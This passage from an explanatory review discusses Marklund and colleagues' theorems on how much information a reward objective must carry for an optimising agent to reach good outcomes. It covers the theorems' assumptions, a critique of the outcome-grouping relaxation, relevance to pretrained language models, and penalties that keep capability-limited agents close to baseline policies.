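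For illustration, if v = 0.5 and u = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The objective then needs about 400 bits if a is one in a hundred, and about 4 million bits if a is one in a million. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes, though these figures are also illustrative rather than measured.

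The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.
- The true reward is independent of what the agent is able to bring about.
- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment and finds the policy with the highest expected score.

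Marklund and colleagues relax the first assumption by dividing outcomes into groups whose members have the same reward. The bound then depends on the chance of attaining at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this need not help, because similar outcomes may all be attainable or all unattainable. But suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63 per cent, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how outcomes resemble each other, which the theorem does not determine.

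Comparing the bound with the number of bits in a training run's rewards would also be misleading for a language model. The designer's message could include human-written text. Pretraining on such text already gives the model much information about human preferences, so feedback would need to supply only what is missing.

A third theorem in the paper concerns agents with limited capabilities. It adds a penalty that keeps the agent's policy close to the best policies available without any information. Under a mild condition, an objective with arbitrarily few bits about r\* can then improve on those policies, provided the agent does not optimise it too hard. Developers impose similar limits when they stop training early or penalise distance from the starting model. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective as the agent acts, so that the designer need not provide all the information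 in advance. They leave open whether their results apply to models whose weights are fixed after training, since these models do not explicitly maximise a reward in use.
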